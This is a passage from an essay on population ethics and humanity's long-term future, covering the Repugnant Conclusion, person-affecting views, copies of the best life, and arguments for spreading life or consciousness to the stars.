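The stakes also depend on whether a surviving civilisation chooses to grow. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares people who would keep the universe uncrowded with residents who oppose new housing near their homes. Existing people have selfish reasons to prevent extinction but few to create as many new people as possible, so a civilisation could survive and still have a small population. One commenter replied that expansion hardly conflicts with existing people's material interests, since the Milky Way alone has enough stars to give each of them a solar system. The commenter thought that if people did keep the rest of the universe empty, it would probably be because they liked it that way.

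### The most welfare need not mean the most people

If every life were equally good, the greatest number of lives would also give the greatest total welfare. But lives can differ in how good they are and in how many resources they require. With a fixed stock of resources, a supporter of the total view should create whichever kind of life yields the most welfare per unit of resources.

Suppose a civilisation has a million units of resources. It could create 100,000 excellent lives, which require 10 units each and have a welfare of 100, or 20 million meagre lives, which require 0.05 units each and have a welfare of 1. The meagre lives would have more total welfare, at 20 million units compared with 10 million. If each meagre life required 0.2 units of resources instead, the civilisation could create only five million of them, with five million units of welfare, and the excellent lives would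 have the higher total. Somebody who wanted the largest possible population would choose the meagre lives in both cases.

A critical level c can reverse the first result. Each life then adds w − c, so the comparison is between (100 − c)/10 and (1 − c)/0.05. The excellent lives have the higher total if c is above about 0.503.

In practice a civilisation could also decide how many resources to give each life. A person needs a certain amount before life is worth living, and each unit beyond that probably helps less than the one before. Suppose a life that receives r units has welfare 20√r − 20, so that one unit is just enough to reach zero. The table shows some ways to divide 144 units.

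| Units per life | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Value if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 0 | 0 | −1,440 |
| 4 | 36 | 20 | 720 | 360 |
| 9 | 16 | 40 | 640 | 480 |
| 16 | 9 | 60 | 540 | 450 |
| 144 | 1 | 220 | 220 | 210 |

The greatest total comes from 36 lives that are clearly worth living. With a critical level of 10, it is better to have only 16 people, each twice as well off. Creating as many people as possible is not best under either theory, because every life takes resources just to reach zero, and bringing 144 people to that level would use all the resources without making anybody happy.

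This would change if each life required fewer resources. If the overhead in the formula fell from 20 to 10, the greatest total would come from 144 lives with welfare 10, half as much per person as before. Copying a digital mind might avoid the long and expensive process of raising and educating a human being, so the overhead could fall much further. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* suggests, however, that digital people might choose tastes that take few resources to satisfy, such as abstract mathematics or writing poetry with friends. The lives that yield the most welfare per unit of resources could then also be very happy, so people in a very large population would not have to be badly off.

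### The Mere Addition Paradox

On the total view, whether the best future contains meagre lives depends on the resources needed to create lives and to improve them. But the view also implies that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better if it were possible. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, while 1.1 trillion people with welfare 1 have a total of 1.1 trillion.

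It would be easy to treat this as a reason to drop the total view. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which he published in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes that harder, because it leads to the same place from premises that say nothing about sums. MacAskill uses a version with three worlds, to which we can give these numbers:

| World | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 billion | 101 |
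| | 10 billion others | 50 |
| B | the same 20 billion as in A+ | 80 |

Moving from A to A+ makes everyone who already exists slightly better off and adds ten billion people with good lives, so it is hard to see how A+ could be worse than A. Moving from A+ to B raises average welfare from 75.5 to 80 and removes all the inequality, which looks like a clear improvement. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A, even though B's population, which is twice as large, consists entirely of people who are worse off than anyone in A.

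We can repeat these steps from B. We improve everyone's life by 1%, add 20 billion people who are half as well off as those in B, and then level everybody to 64, four fifths of what people had in B. Each round doubles the population and reduces each person's welfare by a fifth. After 21 rounds, there are about 21 quadrillion people with welfare 0.92, and by the same reasoning their world is better than A. Its total welfare is about 19,000 times as great, though total welfare appears in no step of the argument.

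Anyone who wants to stop this series has to reject a step in the argument. They could deny that A+ is at least as good as A, but then making everybody better off and adding good lives can make the world worse. They could deny that B is better than A+, but then raising the average welfare of the same people and distributing it more equally can fail to make the world better. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have questioned the assumption that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A. Without that assumption, each world in the series could be better than the one before while A was still better than the last, and a civilisation that always moved to a better world could end up back where it started.

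### Accepting it or moving the line

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. In *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), Michael Huemer argues that we should trust the premises more than our reaction to the result, partly because people have a poor grasp of large numbers. We picture a quadrillion lives much as we picture a billion, so our sense that no number would be enough may only reflect the limits of our imagination. In *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests that most of us overrate how good our own lives are. If ordinary lives in rich countries are only just worth living, people in the huge population would live about as well as we do now.

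These replies do not deal with every version of the case. A world with a trillion people at welfare 1 and a billion people in agony at welfare −100 has a total welfare of 900 billion. The total view therefore ranks it above a world of only a billion people at welfare 100, which has a total of 100 billion. This is an instance of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö's point helps less here because the billion people in agony do not live much as we do now.

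A critical level above zero blocks the original conclusion, because adding people barely above zero then reduces total value. But if the critical level is 10, the same argument applies to people at 11. Ten billion people at 100 have a value of 900 billion, so more than 900 billion people at 11 would be better. Raising the critical level can make the lives in the larger population as good as we like, but *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* describes a high critical level as a double-edged sword.

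A critical level also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, which Gustaf Arrhenius identified: it can be better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good ones. If the critical level is 10, creating one person in torment at −90 lowers the value by 100, while creating 200 people with welfare 9 lowers it by 200. The theory therefore implies that creating the person in torment is better. If the critical level is 50, even lives at 49 lower the value, and adding 101 of them is worse than adding one life at −50. Most people find this at least as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

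Another option is to rank populations by their average welfare, so that a world of people at 1 can never be better than a world of people at 100. Strangely, the best way to divide 144 units is then to spend them all on one person, because that person's welfare of 220 is the highest possible average. The average view also implies that adding people at −90 to a world where everybody is at −100 is an improvement.

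The average view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. In a world of 1,000 people at 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 99.5, so the view favours adding the person at −100. The view also violates separability. If a vast population already exists elsewhere, small additions to it improve the average only if they are above the existing average. Someone on Earth who held the average view would then behave almost exactly like someone with a critical-level view, with the critical level set by how happy distant aliens are.

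Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *The axiomatic approach to population ethics*, describe more complicated rules that do better on some of these tests. These rules avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and never rank a population of lives not worth living above a population of lives worth living, but they violate an independence condition, as one would expect from the paper's own theorem.

### Why every theory has a cost

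Another option is to deny that a greater number of lives can always make up for lower quality. Thornley describes a lexical view that compares populations by their higher goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and counts lower goods, such as sensual pleasure, only to break ties. If lives barely worth living contain no higher goods, no number of them can be better than one excellent life. The view satisfies separability, but the Blackorby theorem does not apply to it because it gives up continuity.

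The view has trouble if we make an excellent life very slightly worse, over and over, until it is barely worth living. At some point in the series, it must say either that one life is better than any number of slightly worse ones or that the comparison breaks down in a way Thornley finds similarly hard to believe. But he adds that ordinary views on which enough good lives can always outweigh better ones have a similar problem at the line between good and bad lives. If that line is perfectly sharp, two hangnails' worth of extra pain could turn a long and turbulent life from one that makes the world better into one that makes it worse.

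Arrhenius showed how general the difficulty is with six impossibility theorems. Each lists a few conditions that seem almost undeniable and proves that no axiology can satisfy them all. One condition is that making everyone better off and perfectly equal is always an improvement. Another is that, for some number of awful lives, adding that many is never better than adding good lives, however many good lives are added and whoever else exists.

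The theorems assume that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of small steps, which people can question. Lexical views deny it, since they hold that no amount of extra pleasure adds up to any autonomy. But Thornley proves a further theorem without this assumption. He replaces a small loss for one person with a small increase in the risk of a loss. It seems that a large enough benefit to others could compensate for the added risk, and the impossibility then returns for theories that rank gambles over populations.

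If every theory violates some compelling condition, implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to disqualify one. Nearly thirty philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Broome, Greaves and MacAskill but not Huemer, agreed in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), that an adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion and that the field has given it too much attention. They did not agree that the conclusion is true. For someone deciding what a civilisation should aim at, the statement removes a quick reason to dismiss the total view, but the other premises still have to be argued over.

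### Copies of the best life

Debates about the Repugnant Conclusion concern how many people there should be and how well off they should be. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill raises a problem that arises even when the number of people is fixed. He compares two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety and live the same life. Most people seem to prefer Variety, but MacAskill shows that two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is better.

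One principle, Pareto, is that if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, that world is better. The other, Anonymity, is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. If Variety contains just three people, with welfare 98, 99 and 100, then raising the first two to 100 while all three go on leading different lives is an improvement by Pareto. By Anonymity, the improved world is exactly as good as a world of three identical copies of the person who had 100 from the start, because both have three people at 100. The three copies are therefore better than the original trio.

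The proof compares only populations of the same size, so changing one's view about population size does not avoid its conclusion. The newsletter version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* points out that average and critical-level views also rank Homogeneity higher, and so do egalitarian views, because copies are perfectly equal.

Nobody has faced this choice before, and attempts to force people to be alike have usually made them unhappy. But if digital minds are possible, a civilisation could search for the kind of life that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and run as many copies of it as its resources allowed. The result would be a monoculture. A tie between two kinds would permit a mixture, but the mixture would be no better than either kind alone.

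How bad this sounds depends partly on what welfare is. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that if everyone is a copy of one person, that person's friends do not exist, so all the friendships in the monoculture are delusions. If real relationships are part of welfare, the copies would be much worse off than they felt. The most efficient thing to copy might then be a whole community, or an improved version of the Earth, and a universe full of those is less disturbing.

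MacAskill rejects the monoculture and has proposed a theory of value, the Saturation View, on which near-duplicates add less and less. But some people accept it. According to *The Reified Referent*, an essay that defends their side, Thornley replied to MacAskill that it seemed obvious to him that Homogeneity is better. He argued that moving to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's better. Even the person who chose Variety would not care about it once living there.

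The essay illustrates this point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the other world, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good. Neither person has any reason to prefer either world, so the author concludes that neither world is better. A commenter on *The Saturation View* thinks we prefer variety because we don't take the example seriously, and imagine being bored in Homogeneity even though the welfare figures already include any boredom.

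In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill concedes that the view will probably not persuade people who do not share his intuition. He asks them to consider choosing, within one life, between a great range of wonderful experiences and the single best moment repeated without end. Many people would refuse the repetition even if they could never get bored. He also notes that a strict Pareto principle rules out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what it does for someone's welfare. This is a real objection for people who believe in such values, but a committed welfarist like the essay's author already rejects them.

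The harder question for supporters of the total view is why they may add up the welfare of strangers when nobody experiences the sum either. *The Reified Referent* calls this puzzling and answers that an imaginary accountant who adds up welfare only counts what people feel, whereas one who prefers variety adds a preference of his own. A commenter replied that adding is also the accountant's choice. Separability supports that choice, but a defender of variety has already rejected separability.

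## Whether value is something to be maximised

Several philosophers deny that if something is good, there is reason to produce as much of it as possible. Anyone who accepts that principle will naturally add up welfare. The philosophers who reject it care how people's lives go, but they deny that the prospect of a good life gives anyone a reason to create the person who would live it. If they are right, a civilisation does not neglect anyone by leaving a million stars unsettled.

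### Making people happy

Narveson (1967) argues in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that even utilitarians need not want more people. He reads Bentham and Mill as saying that everyone should be as happy as possible, which is logically the same as saying that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. So a person who has no children does not violate this principle by not having them.

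Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The king is going to annex a city of extremely happy Martians. The average goes up, but none of the people who heard the announcement becomes any happier. Narveson thinks a couple make the same mistake if they believe that having a happy child increases happiness. The child can't be happier than it was before it existed, and nobody else is happier either, unless the birth has side effects.

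Narveson also explained why people should not create miserable lives. People break the duty to relieve suffering only if they fail to help someone who is suffering. A couple who knowingly have a child with a painful, incurable disease therefore break it, while a childless couple do not, because they have no child who suffers. He saw that, by the same logic, a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would rule out nearly all births, since hardly anyone is as happy as possible. He doubted that there is any such duty.

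His approach has trouble with a case that Parfit made famous. Suppose a woman who conceives now will have a child with welfare 50, and if she waits two months she will have a different child with welfare 80. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, the first child can't complain, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, described Narveson's principle as "person-affecting", meaning that an act is better only if it affects people for the better. Waiting doesn't affect either child for the better, at least if coming into existence is not a benefit.

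The non-identity problem is worse for civilisations than for couples, because any large policy changes who has children with whom, and when. After a few generations, a policy that ruined the climate might have harmed nobody then alive, because none of them would have existed without it.

### Promoting, respecting and keeping

Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, traces the urge to maximise to the assumption that the only proper response to something good is to promote it, which means ensuring that as much of it exists as possible. Someone who wants to promote wellbeing has the same kind of reason to create happy people as to help existing ones. This would be a very odd way to treat most other values. Justice is good, but nobody thinks we should create people so that they can treat one another justly. If we should, no society could be perfectly just, because someone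 could always add more just people.

Thomas Scanlon, one of Frick's supervisors, made a similar point about friendship in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Valuing friendship mostly means being a good friend to the friends one has, so a man who betrays one friend to make several new ones does not show that he values it.

A maximiser can reply that welfare is a different kind of good. Mogensen thinks more welfare is surely always better, but he doubts the same is true of excellence. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. If a civilisation's value depends partly on its achievements, adding a thousand mediocre centuries could reduce that value even if everyone who lived in them was content.

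Frick connects the urge to promote value with the old complaint that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for wellbeing. Suppose somebody could painlessly replace everyone alive with new, happier people, so that total wellbeing rose even after counting the years the victims lost. On the total view, the result would be better. Frick adds that counting happy lives instead of units of wellbeing does not avoid the problem, because one happy person could still replace another.

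A supporter of the total view can condemn the killing as a violation of the victims' rights. They can also deny that adding people up means caring only about the sum, since a doctor who saves five patients instead of one may care about all six and grieve for the one she lost. This is a good answer where people already exist, but a weaker defence of creating people, because a doctor who cares about her patients does not usually want more of them.

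The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when something better could take their place. Mogensen quotes him as defending "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". A museum with this bias would refuse to burn a good painting to get a slightly better one. The bias need not always be decisive, and Cohen did not extend it to things that are bad on the whole, such as unjust institutions. It would favour keeping a civilisation's people, languages and landscapes over replacing them with more efficient substitutes. It applies less to empty stars, where settlers would have little of value to destroy.

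### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Narveson remarked in passing that a duty to keep promises does not oblige us to make as many promises as possible. Frick builds a theory on this comparison between promises and wellbeing. He argues that people's wellbeing matters because people matter, and that a person matters because of characteristics she has, such as the ability to choose her own ends. Someone who never exists has no characteristics, so her lack of happiness is no cause for moral concern. Frick concludes that the happiness she would have had was not in itself a reason to create her.

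Frick argues that we still have a reason not to create a miserable child, even though that child doesn't exist yet either. Similarly, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but owning one isn't a reason to climb it. Anyone who creates a person becomes responsible for meeting a standard, which is that the person's life should be worth living. They can comply by creating nobody or by creating somebody whose life goes well enough. If a particular child couldn't have a good life, they can comply only by not having that child, so they have a reason not to.

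Aaron (2022) argues that Frick's analogies with promises fail, and that acting for others' sake does not imply his conclusion. The essay *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he speaks of "state-regarding" reasons, a term he first uses for reasons to bring valuable things into existence. A utilitarian could agree with him that happiness matters because people matter, and still think there is reason to create more people.

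The main difficulty is that Frick looks for something to regret in the world without the happy child, and finds nothing, whereas the reason against creating a miserable child comes from the world where the child exists and suffers. It can't come from the world without that child, since nobody is there to enjoy having been spared. The world where a happy child exists likewise contains something to welcome for the child's sake, and a critic can ask why this does not count in favour of having the child. Frick answers that if there were such a reason, failing to act on it would be a matter of moral concern. The critic can deny that, since a composer may have a good reason to write a symphony even if nobody could object to her going for a walk instead.

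The comparison with promises also makes life sound rather bleak. Keeping a promise is not usually better than never having made it; what mainly matters is not breaking it. If lives were like that, the best we could say of a wonderful life is that it gave no grounds for complaint. Frick avoids part of this problem by allowing people to satisfy the standard to ever higher degrees. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise his theory but still judge it more plausible than earlier attempts.

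One reason for that judgement could be Frick's answer to the non-identity problem. He says that if the woman is going to have a child, she has a reason to have the one with welfare 80 rather than the one with welfare 50, but she has no reason to have a child rather than none. Having the child at 50 is therefore fine if the only alternative is no child, but wrong if she could have the child at 80 instead.

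Frick states this rule for a choice between one new person and another. A civilisation's decisions nearly always change the number of people too, and the rule alone doesn't settle whether a billion people at 80 would be better than two billion at 70.

### Neutrality at the scale of a planet

If Frick and Narveson are right, planners can ignore how their decisions affect the number of happy people, as they already do in practice. Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?* that when economists value safer roads, they count the people saved but not the descendants those people go on to have. He finds this neutrality very attractive and calls it our most common intuition, but he concludes that it can't be true as a claim about which outcomes are better.

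His main reason is that such neutrality is greedy, as in the case of Ada and her brother's headache. Mogensen gives numbers for a more serious loss:

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | does not exist |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Outcome 2 only adds a life worth living to outcome 1, so by neutrality it is not worse. Outcome 3 has more total welfare than outcome 2, and it is equally distributed, so outcome 3 is better. Outcome 3 is therefore not worse than outcome 1, even though the first person has lost a fifth of his welfare and the only other change, the added life, was supposed to be neutral.

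Neutrality also cancels out benefits. Suppose the first person rises from 5 to 6 while someone else comes into existence at 1. This is worse than both people being at 5, which by neutrality is no better than the first person living alone at 5. So 6 and 1 can't be better than the first person alone at 5, even though the first person has gained.

Broome's larger-scale example is climate change, which he expected to kill tens of millions of people over the coming centuries. It will also change the size of the population, because people who die young have no more children and mass migration alters birth rates. Nobody knows whether the population will be larger or smaller as a result, but he expected the change to last as long as there are people, and therefore to be large. If extra people are neutral, this change probably cancels the harm of the deaths, making climate change neither good nor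 bad. Almost any tax or school reform would be neutral for the same reason, which Broome calls absurd.

He thinks neutrality may still be true as a claim about duty. Humanity as a whole might then be as free to ignore the value of extra people as a couple are to remain childless. If so, a civilisation deciding whether to settle a million stars would be permitted to stay at home, but the maximiser would be right that going is better.

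Frick rejects the split. He derives which outcomes are better from what people have reason to choose, so the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what else was possible. This lets him say that harming someone while adding a happy person does make things worse. Mogensen replies that outcomes like those in the table could come about naturally, with nobody choosing between them, and that it is then hard to see how a list of options could affect which is better.

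### Survival without growth

Narveson thought that a universe with people in it is morally no better than one without, apart from any side effects. Many people find this hard to accept. Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone alive infertile, but so happy that their happiness would more than make up for having no successors. He thought taking it would still be wrong.

Some critics argue that the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives has an even worse implication. If humanity continues, some future people will have terrible lives. If those lives count against continuing and the happy ones count for nothing, it seems we should let humanity die out. Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow, because greedy neutrality also allows happy lives to offset miserable ones. Suppose one person has welfare 5, and adding two people at welfare 1 is neutral. If the newcomers instead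 had welfare −1 and 5, the gain to one would seem to outweigh the loss to the other, so the result would be better than a neutral addition. The original world is therefore not better than one with an extra miserable life and an extra happy one. But anyone who accepts this defence must also accept that new happy lives could cancel whatever good there is in humanity's survival.

Large numbers also matter under the asymmetry. Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* considers a future of 10^16 people. Infantile Tay-Sachs, which kills young children after great suffering, strikes about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, there would be more than 30 billion cases. So someone who sees no reason to create happy people could still have an unlimited reason to prevent miserable ones.

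Other reasons for survival come from what living people care about. Samuel Scheffler, in a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, argues that the imminent end of humanity would threaten our ability to live worthwhile lives more than our own deaths do. Frick explains why with the example of cancer research, which would lose much of its point if nobody were going to benefit. Traditions would also lose their point if nobody were going to carry them on. These reasons require successors but not a growing population. As Frick notes, they probably weaken after a few generations, whereas people also worry about asteroids that may be thousands of years away.

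In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as species, languages and great works of art are. Someone who values a language wants people to go on speaking it, but need not want as many speakers as possible. Frick is answering James Lenman, who compared humans to white rhinos. Lenman doubted that the number of rhinos alive at one time matters, and then asked why it should matter how long they last, given that they will eventually die out.

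Frick wants humanity to last as long as possible, but his aim doesn't require a large population. The brightening Sun will boil the oceans in one to two billion years, so people would eventually have to live elsewhere, though a few settlements would be enough.

This reason for survival depends on humanity being worth preserving. Robert Nozick wrote that, since the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that people who want to conserve valuable things should be uneasy about a species that is driving so many others extinct. And if people want to conserve humanity as it is, descendants who live as software with alien minds might not count as humanity surviving, however happy they are.

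Toby Handfield argues that, in the very long run, the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably eventually favour extinction. Our descendants could then face a conflict between loyalty to one another and a duty to stop prolonging the species.

### What people judge

Frick defends neutrality about creating happy lives partly on the ground that many people find it intuitive, and even Broome, who rejects it as a claim about value, thinks most people share the intuition. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested this and other intuitions in nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. On average, participants judged it good to create a new happy person, contrary to neutrality, and bad to create a new unhappy one.

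Participants treated happiness and suffering differently, calling a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones. When they compared populations, they preferred both higher total happiness and higher average happiness. Some of their answers are hard to defend, such as preferring to add suffering people to an even more miserable world because it raised the average. They gave more weight to the total when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

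These results weaken the claim that neutrality is common sense, at least as a view about what is good. They count less against the view that nobody has a duty to have children, because participants could think it good to create a happy life and still regard doing so as optional.

An earlier study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of British participants thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. When the victims were zebras, about 44% did. Most participants did see extinction as uniquely bad when told that survival would lead to a very good future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber suggest that people normally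 focus on the immediate deaths. If so, participants' initial answers are weak evidence of how much they value future generations.

Judgements about small populations can expose a bad principle. If it is wrong to add suffering people to raise an average in a world of a thousand, it is also wrong in a larger world. But we can't use such judgements to learn how value behaves at astronomical sizes. Suppose one theory gives a population of N equally happy people the value N, and another gives it K(1 − e^(−N/K)), which can never exceed K. If K is 10^15, the two theories differ by about five parts in a million for a population of ten billion, which is too little for any survey to detect. For 10^23 people, the first theory gives a value a hundred million times as high as the second. Choosing between them requires arguments about separability or risk, because intuitions about much smaller populations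 fit both equally well.

### A civilisation without a single purpose

All these views still say something general about what is worth doing. A more radical response is that nobody should try to work out the best future at all. The Cosmos Institute, which supports people who build AI for human flourishing, published a 2026 essay, *Optimization and its Discontents*, that defends this view. The essay replies to MacAskill's proposal that near-duplicate lives add less and less value. It agrees that a varied future is better than one full of copies, but objects to treating variety as one more quantity for a theorist to measure.

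The essay borrows Karl Popper's argument that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Future people will learn which ways of life are worth living, partly through what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". Much of what they learn will be practical knowledge like a craftsman's, which exists only in scattered pieces that no planner could collect. The essay also argues that values gain authority when people propose them, dispute them and sometimes abandon them, a process that a formula tuned to one philosopher's intuitions has not been through.

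This is a strong argument against fixing a detailed plan for the next million years, but a weaker one against ranking outcomes. The essay grants that some futures are much better than others, and a person can hold a theory about which ones while leaving everybody free to experiment. A maximiser who takes Popper seriously might even have more reason to keep options open, since probably nobody has thought of the best kind of life yet. One reader commented that it is unclear whether refusing to think about the question would work out better.

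Even a deliberately modest aim can go badly wrong if people pursue it without limits. Popper proposed such an aim, "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that someone who followed this literally would painlessly kill everybody, though Popper later rejected that reading.

The maximiser's best reply is that a civilisation that declines to choose a purpose still allocates resources. If it lets settlers keep whatever they reach first, most of the galaxies will go to whoever expands fastest, and if it forbids settlement, the stars' energy will go unused. A defender of the essay can say that rules are not purposes, since a court can protect property without telling the owners what to want. But someone still has to decide how much an owner may claim, and whether future people have any claim at all. The essay itself favours conditions in which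 free people can develop in different directions. Providing those conditions takes resources, and the maximiser and Narveson originally disagreed about how many people should have such conditions.

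## Spreading life as far as possible

Some people think the purpose of intelligent life is to carry life, or consciousness, to as many places as possible. This goal differs from seeking a large population or a large sum of welfare, though the three are easy to confuse because they all usually begin with leaving Earth. A civilisation could house 100 trillion people around one star and never go further, or it could cover a million planets in bacteria without adding any people or happiness.

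### Life-centred ethics

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), the chemist Michael Mautner argues that the human purpose is to safeguard and propagate life. He defines life as the cycle, shared by all known cells, in which genes code for proteins and proteins help to copy the genes. Under his "panbiotic" ethics, people should maximise this kind of life in every habitat they can reach, and an act is good if it secures life and evil if it threatens it.

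Mautner measures success by the mass of living matter multiplied by the time for which it exists:

BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt,

where B(t) is the total mass of living things at time t and the integral runs over the habitable lifetime of the universe. The unit is the kilogram-year. Mautner (2005), in *Life in the Cosmological Future*, gives the example of a 50 kg person who lives for 100 years and so contributes 5,000 kilogram-years. Five tonnes of algae contribute as much in a single year. Mautner adds that the quality of life matters and that we may wish to maximise conscious life, but neither appears in the formula.

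He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could be turned into 6 × 10^20 kg of living matter. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years, that gives 3 × 10^30 kilogram-years. If each person needs 100,000 kg of other living things for support, the same asteroids could sustain 6 × 10^15 people, or 60 times a standing population of 100 trillion. (Mautner calls this about 100,000 times the Earth's population, but it is closer to a million times.)

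Mautner imagines people gradually converting all the galaxy's ordinary matter into living things and then into energy, which would sustain about ten billion people for 10^37 years. The galaxy would then have about as many inhabitants as the Earth has now. BIOTA, which measures the amount of life, would be the same if they all lived around one star and used the rest of the galaxy as fuel, or if a million times as many people lived for a millionth of the time. Mautner prefers life to last as long as possible, which is reasonable but requires a further premise. Someone who cares about spread itself would have to count inhabited worlds instead of using BIOTA.

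### Consciousness, superintelligence and the will of the universe

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, usually talks about consciousness rather than life. At Davos in January 2026, as R&D World (2026) reported, he compared it to a "tiny candle in a vast darkness" that could easily go out. When SpaceX took over his AI company xAI a few weeks later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as wanting to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Mediasat's *Elon Musk promises SpaceX connectivity across the solar system* (2026) describes a talk in which a SpaceX vice-president, Michael Nicholls, gave the company's goal in almost the same words.

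In his latest statement, a post quoted in Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), Musk instead called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Musk had long used "biological bootloader" as a warning, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now presents it as a possible success while still voicing concern about safety.

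Mother Jones reads the post as support for successionism, the belief that humans are a stepping-stone to a worthy successor. The post doesn't say that humans should disappear. However, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had already concluded from an interview that Musk would be content with conscious, intelligent AIs whether or not humans survived. The change from consciousness to superintelligence also matters, because a superintelligence that felt nothing could fill the galaxy without extending the light of consciousness. Mautner would count even a conscious superintelligence as a failure if it replaced us. He writes that robots replacing humans would eliminate biological life, and that control should stay with biological brains.

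Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for faster technological progress, especially in AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start it in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to its founding notes, the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more free energy, and has no particular allegiance to biological life. It draws on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who argued that when an outside source of energy drives a system, changes that release more heat are harder to reverse. Over time, matter may therefore settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off.

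### From what life does to what we should do

Mautner and the accelerationists both derive a goal for people from a tendency in nature. Mautner relies on "observational equivalence", the principle that two things are identical if nobody could observe a difference between them. Organisms act as if they were trying to survive and propagate, so he says survival and propagation are in effect the purpose of life. Since we are living beings, he argues, they are our purpose too.

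I think this argument fails for two reasons. A river behaves as if it were trying to reach the sea, but nobody concludes that it has a purpose, let alone one that others should help it achieve. Even if organisms do have the purpose of propagating, a person can ask whether to share it. People who use contraception understand what their bodies evolved to do and choose something else. Mautner grants that all ethics are subjective and says only that science can give them a rational foundation, but the facts he cites would still be true if everyone rejected his ethics.

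A further problem with the thermodynamic version is that the second law of thermodynamics holds whatever anyone does, so obeying it can't be an achievement. If the universe is bound to produce ever greater civilisations, a movement to promote them is unnecessary. If it might not, accelerationists have to explain why the tendency is worth assisting. They can't just say that it is natural, since a nuclear war would also release a great deal of heat. They could argue that intelligence and consciousness are good and that using more energy produces more of both. That is a serious argument, but it justifies the goal entirely by the value of intelligence and consciousness, which people can accept without relying on thermodynamics.

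### How much spread is enough

Musk's candle is an argument for spreading life as insurance, because a single disaster can end life that exists in only one place. This supports some spread, but further spread soon becomes unnecessary. Mautner himself says that seeding a few hundred new solar systems would secure life and leave hundreds of billions of pristine stars to explore. Even if 300 attempts each had only a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

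Some disasters might not be independent. A hostile civilisation, for example, could pursue settlers from star to star. Protection then has to come from distance, and a few settlements far enough apart are safer than a million close together. Mautner would disagree, since he says in one place that dangers to all life are an infinite risk that no finite cause can justify. Taken literally, this makes any extra protection worth any finite sacrifice. But he estimates that the universe can hold at most 3 × 10^59 kilogram-years of life, a finite amount, so he has no reason, on his own measure, to treat the loss as infinite.

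Variety is a better reason to spread life further. *Greening the Universe*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, imagines a universe of "weird and beautiful Earths", where ecosystems descended from ours evolve in new directions. How many worlds this gives us reason to seed depends on how many kinds of ecosystem are possible. If there were a million equally likely kinds, a million seeded worlds would produce about 63% of them and five million would produce over 99%, so further worlds would be nearly all repeats. If the number of kinds is astronomically large, there is reason to seed many more. But variety also requires that settlers be free to differ, and a race to settle the most worlds could make settlers more alike.

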